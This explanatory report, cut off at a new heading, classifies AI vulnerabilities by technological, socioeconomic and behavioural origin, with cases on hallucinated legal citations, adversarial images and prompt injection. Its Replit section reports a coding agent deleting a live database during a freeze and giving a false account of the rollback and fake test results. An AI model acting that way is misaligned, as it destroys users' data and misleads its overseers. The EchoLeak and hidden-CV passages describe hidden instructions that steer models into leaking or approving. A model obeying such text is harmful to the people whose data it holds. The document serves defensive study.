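# Where vulnerabilities in AI systems come from: technology, social and economic conditions, and user behaviour

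## What a vulnerability of an AI system is, and three places it can come from

A vulnerability of an AI system is a weakness in the system, or in the arrangements around it, through which an attack, an error or ordinary use can lead to harm. The word comes from computer security, where it usually means a flaw that an intruder can use. AI systems have many such flaws, but they also have weaknesses that can cause harm without an intruder, as when a chatbot gives a false answer to an honest question and the user acts on it. Some weaknesses come from the technology, some from the social and economic conditions in which companies build and sell AI, and some from the way people use it, though most cases have more than one of these origins.

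Security specialists already define "vulnerability" broadly. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a software-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines it as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The page's possible causes include design decisions and changes in the environment as well as defective code. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, also covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls, and weaknesses that somebody triggers by accident. By that definition, a missing check in an office routine can be a vulnerability even if nobody means any harm.

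The term "vulnerability" is easy to confuse with four related terms. Suppose a company lets an AI assistant read its public mailbox and send files. An outsider can send an email with instructions that the model follows as if they came from the company. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

| Term | Meaning | In the mailbox case |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness through which harm can come | The model does not reliably tell instructions from the text it processes, and the assistant can send files without anyone's approval |
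| Threat | A circumstance or event that could do damage by way of a weakness | A fraudster wants the customer list |
| Exposure | How far a threat can reach the weakness | Anyone can write to the mailbox |
| Incident | An event in which the system plays a part in harm or, on some definitions, near harm | The assistant sends the list to the fraudster |
| Harm | The injury or loss that someone suffers | Customers pay forged invoices |

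Closing the mailbox to outsiders would reduce the exposure, but the vulnerability would remain. The threat also need not be a criminal. NIST's term *threat source* includes situations that may accidentally trigger a weakness, such as a customer's harmless message that happens to read like a command.

There is less agreement on what counts as an "incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event", so the outgoing message could qualify even if a filter stopped it at the last moment. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, requires that harm followed, and several laws use still narrower definitions. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes CSET's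 four-part test for harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires someone who suffered the harm, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between that system's behaviour and the harm.

### The model and the system

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) defines an "AI model" as the large set of numbers, called parameters, that training produces. An "AI system" is the larger system that has the model as a key component, including sensors, hardware, fixed rules and the software that prepares the inputs. It makes sense to add the tools, permissions, operators and users, because they determine what a bad output can do. If the mailbox assistant could not send files, the fraudster's email would at worst produce a misleading summary, even with the same model.

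NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes this point much further. It compares the model to a database behind a website. When an attacker slips commands into a web form and extracts records bit by bit, the database is working as designed, and the fault lies with the website that passed the commands on. By the same reasoning, a model that misreads a doctored image is only applying its parameters, and the application around it has failed to catch a hostile input. The paper allows one possible exception, data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An AI working group that reports to the CVE Board, which oversees the main public list of software flaws, also holds that most issues arise in applications of models.

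The comparison works for access control but less well for reliability, since a database that sometimes returned made-up records would be defective whatever website stood in front of it. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) examines generative AI component by component, from training data to user interface, and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. Most of them differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws and often emerge from the composition of the data, the statistics of learning and trade-offs in optimisation. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because NVIDIA's staff are mainly arguing about where to file a record, and the RAND researchers about where a weakness begins. Treating the whole system as what is vulnerable leaves open whether the weakness lies in the model or in the software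 around it until someone has examined the case.

### CVE, CWE and the weaknesses they miss

How a flaw is filed matters because security teams work from two public catalogues. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each flaw in a product its own number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the recurring types of mistake behind such flaws. For example, the vulnerability database GCVE has a record for CVE-2025-62453, a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code that let an attacker bypass a security feature, and gives its type as CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output. The record also lists the affected versions of Visual Studio Code, those before 1.105.0, so users know what to update.

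A weakness that a model has learned from data is rarely so clear-cut. As Musser and colleagues explain, it arises from the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, and developers often cannot predict it before training. Fixing it may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at ordinary tasks, or not be feasible at all. Some organisations also update their models continuously, so a weakness can vanish or change from one week to the next. It is also hard to decide what counts as an attack. Altering an image to fool a face-recognition system looks like one, but it is less clear whether putting on sunglasses is.

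The cataloguing rules are written for more discrete flaws. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a vulnerability must damage confidentiality, integrity or availability (roughly, the secrecy of data, its correctness, or people's access to it). The main test for giving two flaws separate numbers is whether someone could fix each independently, and a general tendency to make things up has no independent fix. NVIDIA's staff also object that if all models share a property, giving it a number in one model leaves that model's users with nothing to act on.

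The rules forbid anyone to refuse a number solely because a product uses AI. Companies that issue numbers for their own products can still exclude some types of problem, as OpenAI (2025) does. Its policy excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and hallucinations (false content that a model presents as fact), which people are directed to report through other channels. OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers.

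CWE has moved a little further. In April 2026, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a list from MITRE, the non-profit that runs CWE, had four members. The full catalogue reached 956 weaknesses in October, when MITRE also added life-cycle phases for AI because AI development does not always follow the phases of ordinary software (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). In a note on the April list, MITRE acknowledges that it is still hard to tell attacks on AI from the weaknesses underneath them. Anyone who investigates an "AI vulnerability" should also keep in mind MITRE's observation, in the same note, that many public reports describe common mistakes that appear in most kinds of software.

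One alternative, the AI Vulnerability Database, has categories for bias and poor performance as well as security. Krawczyk and colleagues found only 40 vulnerability entries in it, whereas CVE grew by 48,171 records in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). So the lack of a catalogue number is very weak evidence that a system is sound. Having many numbers is not strong evidence of danger either, since participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum stressed that CVE identifies flaws without ranking them, and that risk depends on whether attackers can reach and use them.

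### Three origins

The origin of a vulnerability is the condition that created the weakness or keeps it in place. Technological origins include data, training, model architecture and the surrounding software. Socioeconomic origins include incentives, market structure, institutions and unequal resources, and research on the economics of security covers many of these. Behavioural origins include how people operate, trust, configure or instruct the system, which research on users and security covers.

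Musser and colleagues, who studied a highly technical field of attacks, concluded that the problems "may be as much social as they are technological". Even the CVE rules make a small allowance for social causes. Under them, a change in society, such as changing attitudes towards sending data unencrypted, can create a new vulnerability in an unchanged product. The rules are stricter about user behaviour. An insecure default setting should count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change to the settings by an authorised user should not. The rules therefore tend to keep weaknesses that come from user behaviour out of the catalogue.

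An origin also differs from a proximate cause, which is the last failure before the harm. In the mailbox case, the proximate cause is that the assistant sent the file. There may also be an underlying condition, such as a launch date that left no time to build an approval step. Investigators use "contributing factor" for any condition that made the harm more likely or more severe, and a single incident usually has several.

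### A brief with cases that do not exist

In 2023 lawyers at the New York firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman used ChatGPT for legal research in *Mata v. Avianca* and cited nonexistent decisions to the court. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's running database of such rulings, lists ten instances of fabricated case law for *Mata*. On 22 June 2023 the court imposed a $5,000 fine and ordered the lawyers to send letters to their client and to judges.

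The technological part is that a language model writes by predicting what is likely to come next. Case citations have a very regular form, with two parties, a volume, a page and a year, so a model can produce a convincing one for a case that does not exist. Connecting the model to a library of real cases helps but does not eliminate the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools of this kind. Those tools date from the GPT-4 era, and newer ones may well do better. Still, three US rulings that Charlotin lists for the last days of April 2026 involve lawyers who had used LexisNexis products or CoCounsel, a specialist legal assistant.

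The behavioural part is that the lawyer signs the brief without looking up the cases it cites. This is the proximate cause, and it is what courts sanction. It covers at least two failings. Some lawyers know they should check but don't. In many of the cases Pfefferkorn examined in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, the lawyer had not understood that the tool could be wrong.

Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, took 114 US cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to October 2025, and looked up the 129 firms and government offices involved. Half were solo practices and another 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. She points to social and economic causes, including heavy caseloads, lack of time, too few support staff, and marketing that overstated how reliable vendors' tools were. Her explanation is plausible, but the combined share of about 90% is not enough to establish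 it. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn notes, and she does not compare their share of the cases with their share of lawyers or court filings. Large firms may also catch more false citations before outsiders see them.

The price of legal databases is another reason to turn to a general chatbot, and the record again partly supports this. Only 34 of the 114 cases named a tool. ChatGPT figured in 18 of them, but Westlaw's AI tools figured in six and LexisNexis's in three, so access to a professional research service did not prevent the error. The effect of money is easier to see among people who had no lawyer. They accounted for 160 cases in the same download, more than lawyers did, and Pfefferkorn connects this to most Americans being unable to afford a lawyer. But Charlotin's list also includes a Georgia ruling of May 2026 that involved a prosecutor and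 a judge, and the economics of a small firm cannot explain their troubles.

A model that never made up cases would have prevented the false brief in *Mata*. So would a lawyer who opened each case, and an office with someone to check citations would probably have caught it. It therefore makes sense to ask how much each of the three contributed, but not which one was the real cause. A single case provides little evidence about their relative contributions.

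### Weak systems and susceptible people

Ethicists and social scientists also call people vulnerable when they are susceptible to harm, as people without lawyers can be. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a paper on chatbots that behave like companions, draws on a philosophical tradition in which everyone is vulnerable because everyone depends on others, but some people are more vulnerable than others. It adopts an existing distinction between three sources of vulnerability. Inherent vulnerability comes from human life itself, such as from illness. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances such as poverty or bereavement. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from measures that were meant to help.

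Xu and colleagues argue against fixed lists of vulnerable groups because the same person can be robust in one conversation and vulnerable in the next. They still treat group membership as one factor among several, especially for children. Someone fighting an eviction without a lawyer is in a vulnerable situation in their sense. If a chatbot then fills that person's brief with false cases, its help makes the situation worse, which fits the pathogenic label fairly well.

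Both senses apply in cases like this, so it helps to call the system's weakness a "vulnerability" and the person's position "susceptibility". Using one word for both makes it easy to treat a user who was easily misled as the defect. A vulnerability with a behavioural origin comes from how people and a system work together. Often the weakness is that the setup depends on a tired person noticing something that looks normal.

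### Why the origin matters

Where a vulnerability comes from affects who can remove it. OpenAI can train a model to make up fewer cases, but it cannot reduce a solo lawyer's caseload. A court can require lawyers to certify that the authorities they cite exist, which does not change the model. Neither can do much about the price of legal help.

It also bears on whether the weakness will come back. Alhajjar and colleagues warn that weaknesses rooted in data and architecture can persist from one model version to the next. Working conditions persist too, and fining one lawyer does not change them for the next. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's count at about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90% of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, according to Vaquill, a vendor that tracks the database.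 Part of the rise must reflect wider use of AI and more suspicious judges. The figures do not measure the error rate per brief, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers now draft with AI without incident. But they show that three years of sanctions, court orders and training courses, nearly all aimed at the lawyer who failed to check, have not stopped the problem.

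## Choosing a scheme for classifying vulnerabilities by source

Anyone who investigates a vulnerability needs a consistent scheme, or taxonomy, for recording its origin, because the origin affects who can remove the vulnerability. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 74 documents that classify risks from AI, and observed that people in this field often use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem. None of the main schemes was meant to separate technological, socioeconomic and behavioural origins, so each fits that division only partly. How well it fits depends largely on what its makers wanted to know, such as which component to repair or why a company took a risk.

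### Which part of the system is weak

Alhajjar and colleagues use 31 classes to show where in a generative AI system a weakness arises, down to tokenisation (cutting text into the units a model processes) and the layers of the neural network. The RAND researchers judge that training data carries the greatest overall risk, because poisoned or unverified data can introduce a weakness that carries over into later deployments. Attackers mostly get in at the user's end, through the prompt or documents that the system retrieves and passes to the model.

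Many of these weaknesses can be only partly patched, so the RAND researchers recommend tracking where data comes from, limiting what the system may do, and monitoring it in use. They also recommend large-scale testing under varied conditions, since an attack that fails on one attempt may succeed on the next.

This is the most detailed scheme for technological origins. It has a category for a model trained on unverified data, but no obvious one for a company skipping verification to save money or an operator approving whatever appears on the screen.

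Security researchers can examine an architecture directly, but people who study incidents often have only news reports. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) presents the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, which was designed for that situation. The annotator, a person who labels cases, first records what the AI system was for, which the reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then uses similar past incidents to work out how the system probably works, and from that infers likely technical causes. Annotators can add new causes to the list of labels. They mark each label "known" or "potential" and attach the passage in the reports that supports it.

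In one of Pittaras and McGregor's examples, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him by mistake. The annotation lists limited training data and distributional bias (a skew in the examples from which the software learned) as technical causes. Both are reasonable, but the arrest also depended on the decision to act on a machine translation, and the scheme has no label for that decision. Pittaras and McGregor knew about this gap and planned to bring in specialists in human factors and governance.

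### Who acted, and when

Slattery and colleagues, most of them at MIT or the University of Queensland, built a scheme that does include people. They extracted 1,725 risks from their 74 documents, then adapted an existing list of causal factors until it could accommodate the material. Their causal taxonomy has three attributes:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action.
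- **Intent:** whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each attribute also has the value "other", for unclear or mixed cases, and each risk gets exactly one value per attribute. In the documents, 42% of the risks were attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans, and 62% were placed after deployment and only 13% before it. These figures measure what writers on AI risk chose to discuss, so they don't show how often or why AI systems fail.

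The "human" category is too broad because it covers both a user who trusts a wrong answer and a manager who brings forward a launch to keep up with a competitor. The first weakness is behavioural and the second socioeconomic, and they need different remedies. The "AI" category has a similar problem, since engineers made the decisions that led to the model's behaviour. Slattery and colleagues classified about 21% of the risks as "other" for entity, and they acknowledge that many risks come from the interaction between people and AI systems. They have not tested whether outside coders would choose the same labels.

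Their companion taxonomy of 24 subdomains includes overreliance, competitive dynamics and governance failure, which match the three origins more closely. But it mainly classifies hazards and harms. For example, it lists competition between AI companies as a danger in its own right, without linking it to the particular weaknesses it produces.

### Lists of contributing conditions

Another approach is to list everything that might contribute to risk. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) lists 50 sources of systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm to whole societies or economies. The list draws on 86 documents, selected from 1,452 screened after a search of academic databases. Some sources are technological, such as biased training data and poor resistance to adversarial inputs. Others are socioeconomic, such as development races and dependency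 on a few providers, or behavioural, such as automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking).

The list is useful for checking whether a cause has been missed, but it is poorly suited to classifying cases. It is alphabetical, and its entries are of very different kinds. Some are weaknesses, while others are abilities that could do damage even when they work perfectly, such as the ability to automate jobs. Some entries also overlap heavily, such as "automation bias" and "human choice of overreliance in critical sectors". Uuk and colleagues describe the list as a first version from a rapid review, and they did not assess whether each source is plausible.

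The EU has its own list in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* over several rounds, with comments from AI companies and civil society. The chapter lists 14 model capabilities, such as operating autonomously, and 10 propensities, such as hallucination or discriminatory bias. Another 13 entries cover the model's configuration and surroundings, including its access to tools, the level of human oversight, the release strategy and inappropriate use.

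This list covers technological origins well and behavioural ones in part. It offers little explanation of why a provider would release a weak model. Deadlines, funding and competition are not listed, although the code does ask companies to promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter also applies only to providers of the most advanced models, not to AI systems as such. Providers are supposed to consider the software around a model where they can foresee it, but the chapter does not cover a hospital or law firm that builds a careless process around a sound model.

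### People, institutions and incentives

In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) start from the setting in which people use a model. They call this a sociotechnical system, meaning that technology, people and institutions together determine what happens. They gathered 24 vulnerabilities from research on machine learning and on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems, and grouped them into eight dimensions. They then interviewed 18 professionals, most of whom worked on one of two applications at Dutch banks: detecting financial crime and choosing which customers to email about investments.

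Some of the dimensions are close to ordinary technical faults, such as bias and error in the output, or a mismatch with a world that has changed since training. Misspecification means that people never agreed on what the system should do, or wrote it down wrongly. Interpretation covers staff who misread an output or rely on it too much. Adaptation covers users who work around the designers' intentions, and performative behaviour covers people who change what they do because a model is judging them. Downstream impact means that an error spreads to other processes, and accountability covers cases where nobody knows who is responsible for what. A single vulnerability can belong to several dimensions. For example, a false alarm that an analyst takes to be real involves both an error and a misinterpretation.

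This is the best of the seven schemes for classifying behavioural origins. It covers socioeconomic origins only in part, because Dobbe and Wolters deliberately leave out management culture, the conditions for effective supervision and the political motives for adopting AI. They also did the research in late 2021 and early 2022, before the boom in generative AI. The banks they studied used models that produced scores or alerts for staff to act on, whereas an AI agent can act before anyone has interpreted its output.

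*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) is mainly about incentives. At the time, analysts usually divided AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, where a person uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, and they add a "structural" perspective to cover the pressures that made that step likely. By their test, the structure deserves attention if the level of risk would have stayed about the same had one person behaved differently.

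One example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking, and engineers had switched that brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. A better vision system would not have removed that pressure.

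This scheme is a conceptual argument and isn't based on a data set. It captures socioeconomic origins well but separates other sources poorly, since "accident" covers both a defect in the training data and a careless engineer. It has no clear category for an honest user who trusts a wrong answer. The term "structural risks" can also confuse readers, because the RAND researchers use it for weaknesses inherent in machine learning, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe would mostly classify as accidents.

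| Scheme | Technological origins | Socioeconomic origins | Behavioural origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 31 classes | Yes, in the most detail | No | No, although the user interface counts as a component |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Yes | No | No |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Partly, under "AI" | Under "human", mixed with behaviour | Under "human", mixed with incentives |
| 50 sources of systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with overlapping entries |
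| EU code of practice | Yes, as capabilities and propensities | Little beyond release strategy and scale | Partly, as oversight and inappropriate use |
| Eight sociotechnical dimensions | Yes, in broad terms | Partly, as accountability | Yes, in the most detail |
| Accident, misuse and structure | Partly, under "accident" | Yes | Partly, as misuse or careless engineering |

### The database deleted on Replit

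In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, an AI system that writes and runs code largely by itself. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had also reportedly produced fake data and false test results.

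The public accounts differ on whether the deleted data was recovered. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with an AI-written summary, refers to permanent data loss. Fortune's account, in which Lemkin recovered the data, is more specific and probably right. An investigator would look for missing backups if the data had been permanently lost, but since Lemkin recovered it, the agent's false statement about the rollback matters more.

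The agent also generated the explanation that it had "panicked" when its queries returned no results. This is very weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without reliable access to what produced that behaviour, and the same agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes three schemes for labelling entries, but the entry on this case used only the MIT one. Software assigned the label, subdomain 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", which comes from the taxonomy of hazards and harms. Four of the schemes that deal more directly with causes could classify the case as follows.

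| Scheme | Reasonable labels | What an organisation would probably fix |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Known: an agent in development could alter the live database. Potential: the model does not reliably obey a standing instruction | The agent's access to live data, then the model |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Technical standards for the agent's actions |
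| Eight sociotechnical dimensions | Misspecification of the freeze, error in the deletion, misinterpretation of the rollback message, possibly unclear accountability | The definition of a freeze, the routine for checking what the agent says, and responsibility for recovery |
| Accident, misuse and structure | Accident; structure as a hypothesis | Engineering practice and, if the hypothesis holds, release rules or liability for all vendors |

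Of these labels, coders are most likely to disagree about MIT's. A coder who looks at the command will choose "AI", but one who looks at Replit's decision to give the agent access to live data can just as well choose "human". The choice matters because Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address human-caused risks with training requirements and AI-caused ones with technical standards. But Replit's decision was about engineering, and training users would not have changed it.

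Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data and that this "should never be possible". The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that the separation would prevent this kind of deletion "categorically". If the separation works as described, it protects live data even if the model is no more reliable. An organisation that classified the incident only as "lack of capability" might have bought a better model and left the agent with access to live data.

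Lemkin's own behaviour affected the recovery much more than the loss. Lemkin told Fortune that knowing more about AI's false statements would not have stopped the deletion, but would have led Lemkin to challenge the agent's account afterwards. Only the scheme of Dobbe and Wolters has a precise label for this behavioural weakness.

The published accounts do not show why Replit had not separated the databases earlier. Commercial pressure may have been the reason. Companies were marketing coding tools as agents that could deploy finished software, and customers no longer needed to understand how a database is set up, so a vendor had a reason to remove every obstacle between a request and a working product. It may also have been an oversight. There is more evidence for a structural explanation in the Uber case, where Zwetsloot and Dafoe could point to what the engineers feared and whom they wanted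 to impress.

### Whether technical and social causes can be separated

Some scholars would object to classifying vulnerabilities by source at all. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, argues in a policy brief that focusing on technical solutions implies too narrow a scope of responsibility. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that only assessing the whole sociotechnical system can give a full understanding of risk. Dobbe and Wolters worry that if people describe discrimination as a flaw in a model, technology companies will take over the problem and the public will never debate what would be fair.

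The Replit case illustrates this objection. The missing separation between databases was both a technical fact and a product decision. The freeze was a weakness only because Lemkin expected it to hold. Calling either one purely technical or purely social would be arbitrary. The same is true of biased training data, which is often an accurate record of how an institution has treated people.

Investigators can list contributing factors without treating them as mutually exclusive, since any number of conditions can contribute to the same harm. Access to live data can appear under both technology and incentives if there is evidence for both. An interaction between factors can have its own entry, such as "the user relied on the agent to report the agent's mistakes". The EU's code similarly defines its sources of systemic risk as factors that might create risk "alone or in combination with other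 factors".

This answers the objection as far as remedies are concerned, but it doesn't justify dividing responsibility by percentage. Suppose an agent issues a destructive command in 2% of projects and the command always reaches live data. The risk of losing the database is then 2%. Halving either the rate of destructive commands or the share that reach live data would cut the risk to 1%, and eliminating either would cut it to zero. For prevention, each factor is responsible for the whole risk, so an investigator who attributed 70% of it to the model and 30% to its access would be making up the numbers.

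The critics are also right that a list can look complete when it contains four software faults and nothing about the people who approved the launch, because technical factors are easier to describe and to find from outside. It helps to look for at least one candidate factor under each origin before closing the list, and to write "no evidence found" where the search fails. Lists can also grow without limit, so it is reasonable to stop when nobody can name a change that would have made the harm less likely or less severe.

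### Rules for choosing and using a scheme

The choice of system boundary comes first because it determines which causes a classification can include. If the system is only Replit's model, the deletion is a failure to follow instructions. If the system includes the tools and permissions, the open access to live data is also a possible cause. If it includes the operator and the vendor, so are Lemkin's trust and Replit's release decisions. The AI Incident Database lists Replit as both developer and deployer, but SaaStr was using the agent and could also count as a deployer, which would make it partly responsible for backups. Investigators should record the boundary and what they left out, as Dobbe and Wolters do.

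The scheme should fit the decision it will inform. RAND's classes suit a security team that already knows the weakness is in its model or data. The eight sociotechnical dimensions are a better starting point for reviewing an incident whose cause is unknown, provided the reviewers also apply Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of whether the risk would have remained if one person had acted differently. The 50 sources are useful at the end to check for omissions. A team can sort the results of any scheme by the three origins afterwards.

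A scheme should allow each case several labels. Pittaras and McGregor assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each of their first 41 incidents, without counting causes related to incentives or users. The catalogue *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) has overlapping categories and describes them as an aid to searching. Schemes that force a single choice, as the MIT one does for each attribute, make counting easier but hide the ambiguity in cases like Replit's, where two answers are equally defensible.

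Each label also needs a confidence level and supporting evidence. About half of Pittaras and McGregor's labels were only "potential", because news reports contain so little technical detail. In the Replit case, the agent is known to have had access to live data because the chief executive confirmed it. The evidence that the model failed to obey the freeze comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and the agent's own statements. Commercial pressure should be recorded as a guess until someone has seen Replit's internal messages or interviewed the engineers.

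## Identifying vulnerabilities that come from the technology

Outsiders can rarely inspect the data, training, architecture and software in which technological vulnerabilities arise, so they often rely on indirect evidence, as in the Replit case. Knowing how AI models usually fail makes this evidence easier to judge. Researchers understand four mechanisms fairly well: small input changes that alter a classifier's output, instructions hidden in data, poisoned training data, and made-up answers.

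### Small changes that flip a classifier

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "panda" and "dog". Around 2013 researchers discovered that they could make a good classifier mislabel a photograph by altering its pixels too slightly for people to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation that uses little mathematics beyond multiplication.

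The simplest classifier multiplies each input, such as the brightness of one pixel, by a number called a weight, and adds up the results. If the total, or score, is high enough, the answer is "panda". Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most a small amount ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative one. All the changes then push the score in the same direction:

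shift in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × average absolute weight × number of inputs

With ε = 0.01 and an average absolute weight of 0.1, each input adds 0.001 to the shift on average. A thousand inputs shift the score by 1, and 100,000 inputs shift it by 100, although no input changes by more than 0.01. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights were about equally large, random changes to 100,000 inputs would typically move the score by only about 0.3.

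Deep networks are not linear in this way, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they come close enough, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. To test this, the researchers worked out which way to nudge each pixel to increase a network's error, then nudged all the pixels at once. One network misread 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training a network of the same kind on altered digits cut this error rate to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise left it at 86% to 90%, which fits the idea that the direction of the changes matters much more than their size.

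This account is now mainly of historical interest. It explains why simple attacks work, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that the field has struggled even to fully understand why such weaknesses exist. They also call resistance to small changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

Training on altered inputs is still the most widely studied defence. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 classifiers trained this way with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, correctly labelled 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% under a standard attack. This is progress, because an undefended network usually gets almost none right under that attack. But the defended model still mislabels about a quarter of the attacked pictures, and it is less accurate on unaltered ones than the best ordinary model,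 which scores 99.5%.

Results are worse on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 categories. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examined four leading robust classifiers, which keep 42% to 62% accuracy under attack. The researchers generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of the models disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two models' answers. Each model matched people's choices about half the time. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because exactly one of the two models matched each choice, so the average had to be about 50%.

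A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in creating the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A model that resists small changes therefore doesn't necessarily categorise images as people do. The original problem also persists in general-purpose chatbots. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

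### Instructions hidden in data

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as a single sequence of tokens, or units of text. It uses the whole sequence to predict the next token. Developers can label a passage as an outside document, but the label is also just text in the sequence. The model has learned to give weight to such labels, though nothing guarantees that it will follow them.

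David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL injection is the attack on a website's database that NVIDIA's staff used as a comparison. Programmers can stop it by passing the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs it as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so.

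EchoLeak was a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product that answers employees' questions by searching the emails and files they can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with confidential files and follow the instructions. It then put confidential data into its answer in a form that the employee's software automatically sent to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything.

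An attack using EchoLeak had to get past a detector for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a restriction on where the software could load content from. The company Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the public learned of it in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers, so EchoLeak was a serious vulnerability but not, on most definitions, an incident. Its severity is also a matter of judgement. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

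EchoLeak combined two kinds of technological weakness. DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a report for the British government, classes a weakness as an AI vulnerability if it exists only because the system uses AI, and as an ordinary software flaw if it would persist without the AI. The gap in the link filter was close to an ordinary flaw, while the model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email was specific to AI. The public record does not separate the two. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the whole chain as "command injection", a type of flaw that is older than language models.

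This distinction helps explain why researchers found other routes after Microsoft closed the one that EchoLeak used. In June 2026 The Next Web reported on SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws in Copilot's search function that could expose emails and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary, describes a Copilot flaw that Microsoft patched in August.

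### Poisoned training data

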